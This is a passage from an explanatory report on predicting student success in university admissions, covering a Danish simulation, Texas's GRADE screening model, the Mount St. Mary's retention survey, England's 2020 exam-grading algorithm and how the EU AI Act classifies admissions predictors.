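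An admissions procedure can also start to perform worse, without being changed, because a rival university has changed its own. In 2002 the medical school at Odense added a knowledge test and an interview to its quota 2 admissions. Friedrich, Hackmann and colleagues (2024), in *Interdependent Values in Matching Markets*, found that Odense's dropout rate then fell substantially compared with rival schools. At Aarhus, its closest competitor, dropout rose among students who had preferred Odense. Odense had become better at spotting likely dropouts, so the people it rejected were a weaker group than before. Less motivated applicants may also have applied to Aarhus to avoid Odense's new test.

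## What would choosing applicants by predicted success gain and cost?

A university that has to turn applicants away can reject fewer future graduates by using a predictor than by using grade averages. The best evidence comes from Denmark, where Nielsen and colleagues simulated a 10% cut in admissions. But nearly half of the students rejected under their simplest model would have graduated. Some of those students may also benefit more from a place than the students admitted.

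### The Danish test

Danish applicants apply for specific programmes, such as economics at the University of Copenhagen, and can list up to eight in order of preference. All applicants compete in quota 1, which ranks them by grades. They can also choose to compete in quota 2, where faculty members typically make the selection and the programme must announce its criteria at least a year ahead. Doing badly in quota 2 can't harm an applicant's chances in quota 1. Each applicant gets an offer from the programme she listed highest among those she qualifies for through either quota.

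Nielsen and colleagues trained their models on 376,802 students who entered between 2006 and 2016, then tested them on 47,404 who entered in 2017, 68% of whom completed their programme. The main models used students' school grades, courses and type of school, and the programme they entered. The researchers left out sex, family origin and parents' income to match the objective academic criteria that Danish law permits. The logistic regression used an average grade for each course and each group of subjects. The transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, processed the whole school transcript as a sequence of events.

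Models that used only the grade average and the programme had an AUC of at most 0.646. With the detailed grades, the logistic regression reached 0.685 and the transformer 0.696. Adding further inputs, such as parents' income or the applicant's list of programmes, did not bring any model above 0.705.

To simulate the cut, the researchers removed roughly the lowest-ranked tenth of students in each programme and quota, then checked how many had graduated. The table gives the share of removed students who graduated and so would have been wrongly rejected. An LSTM is an older type of neural network for sequences.

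| Ranking method | Quota 1 | Quota 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current ranking (grades or people) | 55.4% | 64.5% | 56.7% |
| Logistic regression | 45.6% | 58.0% | 47.3% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 45.2% | 57.7% | 47.0% |
| LSTM | 44.9% | 54.8% | 46.3% |
| Transformer | 42.2% | 54.8% | 43.9% |

The paper's ranges for the improvement over current rankings differ because they cover different groups. The models did better by 9.8 to 13.2 percentage points in quota 1, 6.5 to 9.7 in quota 2 and 9.4 to 12.7 overall.

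The cut removed 4,025 students, 8.5% of the total rather than 10%, perhaps because a tenth of a very small programme is less than one person. Selecting by lottery would have excluded about 2,740 future graduates, compared with 2,281 using the current rankings, 1,904 using the logistic regression and 1,768 using the transformer. Using the logistic regression would therefore have excluded 377 fewer future graduates than the current rankings, and using the transformer 136 fewer than the logistic regression.

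The effect on the completion rate is small. Among the students who remained, it would be about 69% with the current rankings and 70% with the logistic regression. Using the logistic regression would exclude only about 14% of the students who failed to complete.

The models were tested on later cohorts than they were trained on, but nobody could have built them in 2017, when most of the 2015 and 2016 entrants were still studying. A model limited to older cohorts might have done slightly worse. Nielsen and colleagues warn that their results do not cover applicants who were never admitted (the selective labels problem), and that other countries may not have such complete records. The models' advantage over the current rankings became less clear beyond the lowest fifth of students.

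### Predictors and human selectors

Selecting by grades or human judgement also produces errors, so an error rate of 47% doesn't by itself rule out using a predictor. The people ranking quota 2 applicants could read essays and CVs that weren't among the models' inputs, yet 64.5% of the students they ranked lowest graduated. Adding the human rankings to the logistic regression's inputs raised its AUC only from 0.685 to 0.688, so what the selectors learned from the essays and CVs seems to have helped little in predicting completion.

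This comparison is somewhat unfair to the selectors. They had to rank applicants on the programme's published criteria, which may not best predict who will finish. Range restriction also affects the comparison, because each programme had already used its own ranking to choose these students. This restriction doesn't matter for deciding which admitted students to cut, but it does for judging how well the selectors ranked all applicants.

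Quota 2 may also be useful for reasons other than how well it ranks applicants. Its entrants had much lower school grades than quota 1 entrants (an average of 5.8 against 7.6 on the Danish scale), but 74% of them graduated, compared with 67% of quota 1 entrants. Gandil and Leuven's results suggest that self-selection may explain much of this.

Two of the researchers described an earlier version of the study in a 2023 CPH Tech Policy Brief. Their first recommendation was to use the predictions to support students at risk by offering them guidance, though they also recommended re-examining quota 2.

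### The arithmetic of wrongful rejection

Suppose a university has 1,000 entrants, of whom 750 would graduate, and it considers rejecting 100 of the 1,000. With a predictor about as good as the Danish ones, 50 of the 100 rejected would have graduated, compared with 60 if the university used its current ranking.

| Policy | Entrants | Graduates | Future graduates rejected | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
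| Admit everyone | 1,000 | 750 | 0 | 75.0% |
| Reject 100 by lottery | 900 | 675 | 75 | 75.0% |
| Reject 100 by current ranking | 900 | 690 | 60 | 76.7% |
| Reject 100 by predictor | 900 | 700 | 50 | 77.8% |

If the university has room for all 1,000 applicants, using the predictor instead of admitting everyone raises the completion rate by 2.8 points but produces 50 fewer graduates. A university judged by its completion rate would still appear to have improved. Using the predictor would also spare 50 people from enrolling and dropping out.

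If the government has already cut 100 places, someone will lose a place under any rule. Selecting by predicted success then yields 10 more graduates than the current ranking and 25 more than a lottery. Nielsen and colleagues simulated this situation, and the case for selection is strongest here.

The gain of 10 graduates is the net result of a larger exchange of places. Suppose the current ranking and the predictor agree on 50 of the 100 people to reject, and 25 of those 50 would have graduated. Switching to the predictor would then admit 35 future graduates whom the current ranking would have rejected, and reject 25 other future graduates whom it would have admitted. The university would have to justify the decision to those 25.

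In general, if a share g of entrants would graduate, the university rejects a share s, and a share w of those rejected would have graduated, the completion rate rises by

s × (g − w) / (1 − s)

For the predictor, the increase is 0.1 × 0.25 / 0.9, or 2.8 percentage points. Even a perfect predictor, with w equal to zero, could raise the rate by only 8.3 points with a cut of this size.

### Base rate, validity and the share admitted

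In 1939, H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that show how much a test improves selection. Their tables combine the share of applicants who would succeed if all were admitted, the share the institution admits, and the test's validity, which is the correlation between its scores and later performance. They assume that scores and performance both follow bell curves and that success means performing above a fixed level. The success rate among those admitted is then

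P(score above cut-off and performance above the level) / P(score above cut-off)

The same assumptions give these success rates:

| Would succeed if all were admitted | Validity | Admit 90% | Admit 50% | Admit 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 52% | 60% | 71% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 54% | 67% | 84% |
| 75% | 0.3 | 77% | 83% | 89% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 79% | 88% | 96% |

The predictor in the example of 1,000 entrants has a validity of about 0.4, and a better one would make little difference there. When a university admits 90% of applicants and 75% of them would succeed, raising the validity from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 2 percentage points to the success rate. When it admits 10% and half of applicants would succeed, the same improvement adds 13 points. A vendor could therefore quote a large gain from a highly selective institution to a university that admits nearly everyone and would get almost none of it.

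The tables describe only the applicants who are admitted. Suppose 750 of 1,000 applicants would succeed if admitted, and a university selects 100 using a predictor with a validity of 0.5. About 96 of those 100 would succeed, but so would about 654 of the 900 it rejects. A lottery would reject about 675 applicants who would have succeeded. Nearly all of these rejections result from the shortage of places, so a more accurate predictor could prevent few of them.

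### The estimate of 86 million dollars

Nielsen and colleagues estimate that ranking applicants by logistic regression would bring the Danish government $86 million more in revenue for each year's intake than making the same cut with the current rankings. They multiply the 377 additional graduates by about $230,000 in tax from each. To get the tax figure, they start from an estimate that higher education is worth 2.4 million kroner to a person, presumably over a lifetime, apply an income tax rate of 37.7% and a consumption tax rate of 23%, and convert the result to 2016 prices.

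The figure of 2.4 million kroner is cautious, since the estimates for different kinds of higher education go up to 8.9 million. However, the calculation applies consumption tax to the full amount, including the money people have already paid in income tax and can't spend. Correcting this would lower the estimate to about 74 million dollars.

More seriously, the calculation treats each additional person who completes a programme as someone who would otherwise have had no higher education. Many would have graduated from another programme, judging by the small effect Gandil and Leuven found for quota 1 offers.

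*Admission to higher education programmes and student educational outcomes and earnings* (Heinesen, 2018) examines first-time applicants on either side of the grade cut-off for the university programme they most wanted. The Rockwool Foundation's *Optagelse på den foretrukne lange videregående uddannelse har ingen betydning* reports the result that admission made no difference to the level of education they reached or to their later earnings. If that holds for the students in the simulated cut, the revenue gain could be a small fraction of 86 million dollars, and wrongful rejection would do less harm than the count of 1,904 rejected graduates suggests.

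Unlike a single rejection, though, a national cut leaves fewer places elsewhere. Nielsen and colleagues assume that such a cut would not change how students switch between programmes. Gandil describes chains of substitution in Danish admissions, where changing the number of places at one programme moves applicants through others and can weaken or strengthen the intended effect. Rejected applicants may also reapply. Graber and Kirkebøen (2026) note that some applicants rejected by Norwegian nursing programmes do so and later qualify as nurses.

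Nielsen and colleagues weigh the revenue against initial costs of 1 million dollars and running costs of 16.6 million a year. The running costs include an estimated loss of 15.6 million from people overriding the model. That estimate, which the researchers call very uncertain, assumes that officials would override 18% of the model's decisions, a rate taken from bail judges. The transformer's 136 additional graduates would be worth another 31 million dollars by the same method, but its decisions would be much harder for officials to explain to applicants.

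### Fairness in the Danish data

Nielsen and colleagues compared students by sex, immigrant background and parents' socio-economic status. They measured the gap between two groups' ROC curves, which is zero when a method ranks students equally well in both. The gaps were similar for the current rankings and every model except the LSTM, which had smaller gaps on all three characteristics. The 2023 brief, based on the earlier models, had found grade-based admission slightly fairer than the alternatives.

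The tests found no sign that the models' scores were miscalibrated for any group. But error rates differed in nearly every comparison, as Chouldechova's formula would suggest, and the differences generally disadvantaged historically worse-off groups, and also men. A government considering such a cut would need to know how many students from each group would lose their places, which a comparison of ROC curves doesn't show.

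### Who gains most from a place?

Choosing the applicants most likely to graduate can waste places on people who would do well anywhere. Suppose a university has one place left and two applicants:

| | Graduates if admitted | Graduates elsewhere if rejected | Added by the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger applicant | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Weaker applicant | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

Selecting by predicted success would admit the stronger of the two applicants, and on average 1.2 of the two would graduate. Admitting the weaker one instead would raise that average to 1.45. The same problem arises with advising calls.

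Studies of people who only just get into university suggest that the benefit can be large for weak applicants. *The Returns to College Admission for Academically Marginal Students* (Zimmerman, 2014) compared applicants just above and just below a grade requirement at Florida International University. Applicants the university rejected rarely got into any other state university. Those near the cut-off had an average test score at the 21st percentile of school leavers planning to attend college. About 48% of the marginal entrants graduated within six years, so a university that required a better-than-even chance of graduating might well have rejected them. Yet 8 to 14 years after leaving school, those who got in earned 22% more than similar applicants who did not.

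*Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (Mountjoy, 2025) uses hundreds of test-score cut-offs across public universities in Texas to estimate how enrolling affects marginal applicants. Enrolling raised their chance of ever earning a bachelor's degree from about 41% to 53%, and their later earnings by 8%. The earnings gain is smaller than in Zimmerman's study, which Mountjoy attributes partly to the students' alternatives. Half would have gone to another four-year college anyway, and on average they gained one extra year of university education, compared with about three in Zimmerman's. Even so, Mountjoy estimates an annual return of 26% for the students and 7% for the government's budget.

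Smith, Goodman and Hurwitz estimate in *The Economic Impact of Access to Public Four-Year Colleges* that enrolling at a public four-year college in Georgia raised marginal students' household income by about 17% around age 30. The gains were larger for students from low-income schools.

Completion rates can also miss part of the benefit of a college place. *Degrees of Mobility* (Burland, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in which high-achieving, low-income pupils were randomly chosen to receive an early guarantee of free tuition at the University of Michigan. The offer had no effect on the share with a degree after six years, but it raised the share with a degree from a highly selective college by 12 percentage points. The researchers project that this will lead to higher earnings. Their projection relies on the average earnings of each college's students, so some of the difference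 may reflect who attends those colleges.

### The reply from scarcity

Defenders of selection can point out that these gains are all averages. In Chalkbeat's *Who should go to college*, Mike Petrilli of the Fordham Institute, an American education think tank, argues that only about 40% of school leavers have shown they are ready for college and that sending the others could leave them with debt but no degree. Nearly half of Mountjoy's marginal entrants never earned a bachelor's degree, and enrolling added an average of $5,300 to their student loans. Students from low-income families gained less than others because they spent more time enrolled but completed fewer degrees. In Florida, Zimmerman found gains close to zero for women and for students who did not receive free school lunches. Many of those who dropped out could therefore have ended up worse off, even though the average gain was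 positive.

Dropping out is also costly to others. Danish institutions admit 65,000 people each year, and roughly one in three leave early, according to *Leveraging prediction tools and information disclosure policies to improve school choice* (Bjerre-Nielsen, Lassen and Chrisander, 2020). Danish students pay no tuition, so taxpayers bear much of the cost.

The cut-off studies also measure how a place affects the student who gets it, but not how missing out affects the student who would otherwise have had it. Black, Denning and Rothstein (2020) make this point in *Winners and Losers* about selective colleges, where admitting one student means rejecting another. If both would gain equally, choosing the one more likely to finish loses nothing.

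Evidence from California suggests that weaker-looking applicants may gain as much from attending a selective campus as stronger-looking ones, or more. Bleemer (2021), in *Top Percent Policies and the Return to Postsecondary Selectivity*, studied a policy that gave a large admissions advantage to the top 4% of pupils at each school. The students it brought into selective campuses had test scores at the 12th percentile of their new peers, on average. Attending those campuses raised their chance of earning a degree within five years by 30 percentage points, and they gained at least as much as peers with higher scores. This is good evidence against ranking by test scores alone, but weaker evidence against using a predictor, because these students were at the top of their own schools and a model that used class rank might have rated them highly.

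Choosing applicants by predicted success may also draw talent away from where it would be more useful. *The Allocation of Talent Under Perfect and Imperfect Information* (Petersen and Strabo, 2026) models a college that can't observe applicants' skills exactly. The college gains by favouring applicants who are also good at unrelated work, because someone who has attractive alternatives and still applies is probably strong in the college's own field too. Petersen and Strabo call this talent hoarding and find patterns consistent with it in Danish data. A predictor trained on completion could learn to favour the same applicants without anyone intending it.

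To rank applicants by how much a place would add, the university would have to estimate how each person would do if rejected. It would sometimes turn away excellent applicants because they had good alternatives, and pupils might then have a reason to look weaker than they are. Researchers in Denmark could measure how much this ranking differs from one based on predicted success, because Danish registers record which other programmes and jobs rejected applicants enter. They could score everyone near an admission cut-off with a model like that of Nielsen and colleagues, then compare how much an offer adds for people with low and high predicted success.

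## What happened when universities sorted people this way?

The Danish cut was a simulation, so nobody lost a place because of it. Elsewhere, predictions have affected real applicants and students, but none of the first three cases below involved a tested prediction of who would graduate. A computer science department in Texas predicted its own admissions committee's decisions, a university president in Maryland wanted to use a new survey to help remove students, and England's exam regulator predicted the results of exams that nobody sat.

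### GRADE at the University of Texas

In the early 1990s, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin received about 200 PhD applications a year, and at least two people reviewed each one. By 2013 it received nearly three times as many. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) built a logistic regression to reduce the reviewers' work and describe it in *GRADE*. They trained it on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, using grades, test scores, previous universities, research interests and the words in recommendation letters.

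The model learned to predict whether the committee had admitted an applicant. It had no data on how admitted students did afterwards, so even perfect accuracy would not have shown who would finish a doctorate. Predicting the committee's decisions does avoid the problem of selective labels, because the department knows its decision on every applicant, including those it rejected. Such a model is therefore easy to test, but the test measures only how well it reproduces those decisions.

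GRADE converted each applicant's estimated chance of admission into a score from 0 to 5, which determined how closely a reviewer had to read the file. In 2013 it divided 588 applications like this:

| GRADE score | Files | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | 27 | Quick check |
| Between 3.83 and 4.4 | 148 | Full review |
| 3.83 or below | 413 | Quick check |

In a quick check, the reviewer looked for things that GRADE's score did not include, such as publications, awards and the letter writers' reputations. If the reviewer agreed with the score, it stood; otherwise, the reviewer did a full review. The committee then took a second look at 103 files that were near the cut-off or had caused a large disagreement. For 362 applicants, the quick check was the only review.

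Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that reviewing took 145 hours instead of 549, a saving of 74%. The estimate of 549 hours assumes that each full review would have taken about a third longer without GRADE. The 145 hours leave out 150 full reviews that committee members did against the chair's instructions. If those were included and every full review took 20 minutes with or without GRADE, the saving would be about half.

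The committee admitted 92 of the 588 applicants and rejected 496, which the paper misprints as 546. GRADE's accuracy of 87.1% means that it was right about 512 applicants, only 16 more than if it had rejected everyone. Waters and Miikkulainen point out this weakness and argue that GRADE was most useful for finding clear rejections, since it could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes. But that half is about 250 people, and GRADE sent 413 low-scoring files for a quick check. The department therefore relied on brief human checks in a range where GRADE did make mistakes.

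The test was also not independent, because the reviewers in 2013 could see GRADE's scores. An accuracy figure from the previous year's trial, in which reviewers could not see the scores, would be more informative.

The department used GRADE for seven years with little outside attention. On 30 November 2020, Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics, criticised it on Twitter, a day before its designers gave a talk at the University of Maryland. During the talk, the department tweeted that it had phased GRADE out and mentioned that such systems could encode bias. A spokesperson later said the department had stopped using it in early 2020 because it had become hard to maintain, according to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020). Both reasons could be true, but neither refers to a measured bias. Manish Raghavan, who researched algorithmic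 bias at Cornell University, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that nobody seemed to have audited how scores differed between groups.

Miikkulainen defended the process by saying that it had not added bias, as far as the designers could measure. When they gave the model gender and ethnic origin as inputs, it assigned them zero weight, which he took to mean that reviewers had not used them. The zero weights are weak evidence of this, because the fitting method penalises every weight and set all but 58 of the 427 to zero. A zero for gender means only that gender added too little to a prediction that already used grades, universities and letters. Critics replied that those other inputs could carry the bias, for example if the model undervalued women's colleges and historically Black universities.

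The critics had no evidence that decisions made with GRADE were less fair than the committee's would have been without it. But Steve Rolston, who chaired Maryland's physics department, warned that a reviewer who had seen a low score would probably read the file less favourably, which would make the human check a weaker safeguard. The department using GRADE could have measured this effect by hiding the scores from reviewers for a random sample of files.

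### The survey at Mount St. Mary's

Mount St. Mary's University is a small Catholic institution in Maryland where 78% of first-year students returned for a second year. In 2015 its new president, Simon Newman, had his office prepare a survey for incoming students. The survey did not use machine learning, and because it was new, the university could not yet have checked whether the answers predicted who would leave.

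Students took the survey at orientation on 22 August. According to its introduction, the survey would help them discover more about themselves and had no wrong answers. A former philosophy teacher at the university said the questions covered how often students had felt depressed or disliked and whether their families had money problems (Scott, 2016, *Mount St. Mary's president resigns in the wake of "bunnies" comment*).

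The evening before, Newman had told the provost by email that his short-term goal was "to have 20-25 people leave" by 25 September. He expected this to raise retention by 4–5%. The university counted its students on 25 September for its report to the federal government, so anyone who left earlier would not appear in the retention rate. The student newspaper, The Mountain Echo, published the email in *Mount President’s Attempt to Improve Retention Rate Included Seeking Dismissal of 20-25*.

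An earlier class had begun with just over 480 students. With 480 entrants, the arithmetic would be:

| Policy | Students counted | Return for second year | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 480 | 374 | 78% |
| Remove 25 who would all have left | 455 | 374 | 82% |
| Remove 25, of whom 15 would have returned | 455 | 359 | 79% |
| Persuade 20 more to return | 480 | 394 | 82% |

A university judged by its retention rate gets as much credit for removing 25 future dropouts as for persuading 20 students to stay. It even gains by removing students who would probably have returned, as long as their chance of returning is below the 78% average. In the third row, 15 students who would have returned lose their places, and the rate still rises by a point. The rate would have risen by 4 points or more only if almost every student removed had been a future dropout.

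Greg Murry, who directed the first-year programme in which students took the survey, told Newman that nobody knew enough to make such a list and that some of the students might succeed. According to Murry and an economics professor who was present, Newman replied that there would be "some collateral damage". He also said that staff thought of students as cuddly bunnies but had to "drown the bunnies". The associate provost had already said that the university could dismiss students for not attending or for causing a disturbance, but not because it expected them to fail. Staff let the deadline pass without handing over any names.

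Newman told The Washington Post, in an interview reported by Inside Higher Ed, that he wanted to intervene early to help struggling students, some of whom might see that they would be better off at a cheaper public institution. The trustees investigated and supported him. Mount St. Mary's University's *Message from the Chairman of the Board of Trustees* describes a genuine retention programme that would find and help at-risk students in their first six weeks and, if necessary, end in a conversation about leaving, with a tuition refund. The trustees criticised Newman's metaphor and the way the programme was introduced, but blamed the controversy on a small group of faculty and recent graduates who wanted him out.

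Newman set the number of departures and the date before term began. A programme meant to help students would need neither, though an early refund could be a kindness to a student who was certain to drop out. In February 2016 he demoted the provost, who had criticised the plan, and fired two professors, whom the university later reinstated. He resigned on 29 February.

Scott also interviewed Grace Wagler, a third-year student who had struggled to adjust when she first arrived and had phoned her mother in tears every day. Wagler thought the survey might have picked her out, and said she would have left if anyone had suggested leaving.

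### England's exam grades in 2020

Universities in England usually make offers that depend on applicants' A-level results, the exams taken at about 18. When the government cancelled the 2020 exams because of the pandemic, it directed the regulator, Ofqual, to produce grades without letting them rise too far above those of 2019. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how the algorithm then worked:

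1. It took the grades that the school's students had achieved in the subject over the previous three years.
2. It adjusted them if the 2020 students had better or worse earlier exam results than those students.
3. It gave out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

In a large class, the grade a teacher proposed did not directly affect the result. In Ofqual's worked example, 4 of 89 students at a school had failed a subject over three years. If 30 students with similar earlier results took it in 2020, about one would fail, and it would be the student the teacher had ranked last, even if the teacher expected her to pass.

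Ofqual compared 11 versions of the method by using older results to predict 2019 grades. It kept the 2019 grades out of the historical data, as a proper forward test should. But the method also needed a ranking of students, and teachers had not ranked the 2019 students, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks. This is leakage, because the 2020 rankings were based only on teachers' judgements. Ofqual acknowledges that its accuracy figures assume correct rankings, but describes tied marks as the only limitation of the substitution.

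Among schools with at least ten entrants, more than 90% of the predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested. But Ofqual's figures for 2019 imply that giving every student a B would have been within one grade 68% of the time. An applicant can also lose a university place because of a one-grade error.

Ofqual's algorithm lowered 39.1% of the grades that teachers had submitted (Whittaker, 2020, *A-level results 2020*), or about 281,000 of 718,276. It raised only about 2%. The share of grades at A or A* fell from 37.7% in the teachers' assessments to 27.6%, compared with 25.2% in 2019 (Tes, 2020).

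Some of the lowered grades may have been accurate. Teachers' grades would have raised the share of grades at B or above from 51% to 65% in a single year, and most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so accepting every teacher's grade would have been unfair to students with strict teachers. But nobody could tell in which of the 281,000 cases the student would have earned the teacher's grade in an exam.

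Accounts also differed on who had suffered most. A news report carried by AACRAO, an American association of university registrars and admissions officers, said that disadvantaged pupils were the worst affected. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the adjustments were similar across social groups overall. They were larger for better-off students at A and A*, and larger for poorer students at lower grades, so both accounts could be accurate, depending on the grade.

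Two other inequalities are clearer. The algorithm gave more weight to teachers' generous grades in very small classes, where past results were too few to be reliable. This particularly helped private schools. The algorithm could also give an excellent student too low a grade if their school had weak past results. Ofqual knew of this second problem and estimated that it affected about 0.2% of grades, which would be about 1,400 at A level. It could not identify those grades in advance and relied on appeals to correct them.

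On 17 August, four days after results day, Ofqual announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* that it was replacing the algorithm's grades with the teachers' grades. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that students kept the algorithm's grade where it was higher.

Taylor gave a fuller explanation to a parliamentary committee in September. He apologised, but said that the algorithm had worked as intended and that a better one would not have made the outcome much more acceptable (Ofqual, 2020). He said students would not accept losing grades and university places on the basis of rankings and statistics when they had had no chance to show what they could do. In an earlier consultation, 89% of respondents had agreed with the aims of standardisation, but this general support was evidently a poor guide to how people would react once standardisation affected them.

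Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland withdrew similar models, which supports Taylor's view that the problem went beyond one faulty design. The objection is weaker against a predictor that uses applicants' own exam results, which they have had a chance to influence, but it applies fully to any input that describes other people, such as the past results of an applicant's school.

### What colleges use now

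US colleges that acknowledge using AI in admissions mainly describe it as a way to process documents. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reports that Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology are among those turning to AI to help review applications, and that thousands of applicants would get faster decisions as a result. A USC alumni article names two other universities that use a commercial tool called Sia to extract courses and other information from transcripts.

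The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill faced complaints in 2025 after its student newspaper revealed that software was evaluating the grammar and style of applicants' essays. The university then updated its website, which says that AI provides "data points" about essays and transcripts (Fortune, 2025). *What is Legacy Admissions?* (2026), from Collegewise, a company that advises applicants, said in November that only a few colleges openly use AI to help read applications, but others may do so without announcing it.

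Extracting a list of courses and scoring an essay are different tasks from predicting a student's success. If a college trains an essay scorer to match its readers' past scores, the software predicts what score those readers would give. To find out whether those scores are related to how students do in college, the college would have to compare them with later grades or graduation.

Researchers are also still building models that copy whole admission decisions. In *A Predictive Decision Support System for Student Admissions of Isabela State University* (June 2026), Lagarteja used 24,278 applications to a seven-campus public university in the Philippines. The models predicted whether applicants were admitted, using inputs that included school grades, entrance exams and interviews. On a randomly chosen fifth of the records, a neural network and a logistic regression were both 83.16% accurate.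 The logistic regression had a slightly higher AUC (0.90 against 0.89), but Lagarteja chose the neural network because it identified more of the admitted applicants (80% against 74%).

The baseline, meaning the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome, is hard to establish because the paper's figures conflict. The reported accuracy, precision and recall together imply that the university admitted about half of the applicants. The table of right and wrong predictions implies 34%, and it adds up to 24,690 people, more than the whole dataset. The baseline is therefore about 50% or about 66%, and the model beats either. But some of its correct predictions may have been easy. At least a quarter of applicants had an interview score of zero, perhaps because they never attended, and predicting their rejection takes little skill.

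The test did not include any student's results after admission, so it does not support Lagarteja's claim that the system can help the committee prioritise the applicants "most likely to succeed".

To study the risks, Van Busum and Fang (2024), in *Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions*, trained models to copy admissions decisions on 19,500 applications to the science school of an urban American university. The models matched the school's decisions 80–89% of the time, which is not especially high given that the school decided mainly on grades and test scores and the researchers had both. Two of the three main models wrongly rejected non-white applicants more often than white applicants, and first-generation students more often than others. A model that copies past decisions can therefore treat some groups worse than those decisions did.

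The weakest evidence comes from *LLM-Augmented and Fair Machine Learning Framework for University Admission Prediction* (Abbadi, Himeur and colleagues, 2025), which describes its system as deployable. The best model's accuracy rose from 86.5% to 91.0% after the researchers deleted 39 "anomalous" records from a set of 400. These included strong applicants labelled as rejected and weak ones labelled as admitted, which are the cases such a model gets wrong. The original accuracy implies about 54 errors. If 22 of those were among the deleted records, accuracy would reach 91% without any improvement in the model. The researchers also generated the applicants' personal statements from their other data and had GPT-4 score them, so the scores could add no new information about the applicants.

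The table sorts these systems by what they predict.

| System | What it predicts | Success or selector? |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | The committee's decision | Selector |
| Isabela State University | The university's decision | Selector |
| Van Busum and Fang's models | The science school's decision | Selector |
| Abbadi and colleagues' model | A recorded chance of admission | Selector |
| Ofqual's algorithm | The grade in a cancelled exam | Success at school, not at university |
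| Mount St. Mary's survey | Who would leave | Success, but untested |
| Danish simulation | Who would complete the programme | Success, but not used for admission |

Apart from saving time, there is a reasonable case for training a model to copy the committee, because human reviewers are inconsistent. At Texas, two people reading the same file gave scores within 0.2 points of each other only about half the time, whereas a model always gives the same file the same score. That consistency is useful if the committee's past choices were mostly good. Texas could have begun to check this by comparing GRADE's scores for admitted students with who finished the doctorate. Range restriction would have made the scores look weaker than they were, but the comparison would have tested them against student outcomes rather than the committee's decisions.

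## What do the rules require before a predictor affects admission?

No law discussed in this section explicitly requires a university to compare an admissions predictor with a do-nothing baseline or test it on a later cohort. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence about rejected applicants, but its duties for admissions systems don't start until 2 December 2027. The clearest limit in US federal law is on the use of race.

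### Validity belongs to a use

Three American associations, including NCME, jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional guidelines on testing. The current edition dates from 2014 (NCME, *Testing Standards*). The 1999 edition had already stressed that validity depends on how people interpret and use the scores and is not a property of the test itself (NISS presentation, 2015). Anyone who puts a test to an unvalidated use must justify that use, with new evidence if necessary.

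The principle still applies even though the Standards have no legal force of their own and a model that combines grades with website clicks may not count as a test. If a trial at Ruth's university showed that phoning flagged students keeps more of them enrolled, that would justify the calls but would give the admissions office almost no basis for deciding whom to reject. The predictor's accuracy wouldn't apply to admissions either, because three of its five inputs don't exist when someone applies, and the university has no outcome data for the applicants it rejected.

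### Which predictors the AI Act covers

The AI Act allows universities to use admissions predictors but classes them as high-risk, which brings extra duties. Point 3 of its Annex III lists four high-risk uses in education:

- deciding who gets access or admission to an institution or programme, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, for example by marking exams
- assessing what level of education someone will receive or be able to access
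- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give examples of each. They aren't binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), a newsletter, reported that the final version was due by the end of the year. Applied to the kinds of system already described, the draft suggests the following:

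| System | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants by predicted completion | High-risk | It helps determine admission |
| Scores files for a committee, as GRADE did | High-risk | A human decision at the end doesn't change the purpose |
| Places students in a lower or higher course | High-risk | It assesses the level of education |
| Extracts courses from transcripts | Exempt | It only prepares the file |
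| Checks past admissions decisions for inconsistencies | Exempt | It doesn't replace or influence those decisions |
| Tells advisers whom to phone | Probably not high-risk | It supports students without deciding their path |

The last row is an inference, because the draft's education examples don't mention dropout warnings. The nearest example is a learning analytics platform that tracks students' engagement and progress and informs their teachers. The European Commission places it outside the high-risk category because such systems generally don't make final decisions about a student's education.

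Dropout scores are a form of profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The exemptions in the table don't apply to systems that profile people, but this matters only if the system falls within one of the four uses. A predictor used only to prompt phone calls doesn't become high-risk just because it profiles students.

Georgia State's advice to aspiring nurses would be harder to classify. The draft covers tools that an institution uses to assign students to programmes, but not tools that help students choose their own courses. An adviser's use of a tool to show a student a low predicted chance of getting into nursing falls somewhere between the two.

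If a university starts using a support tool to select applicants, Article 25 of the Act can give it the duties of a provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed. This is consistent with the principle in the Standards that a new use needs its own justification.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude some uses of logistic regression, so a university with a simple model like Ruth's could argue that the Act doesn't apply to it. That would be odd, because logistic regression often ranks students about as well as more complex models.

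### What the duties would demand

WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) lists the main duties of a provider, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, registration in an EU database and monitoring after launch. A university that builds its own predictor has these duties as well as those of a user.

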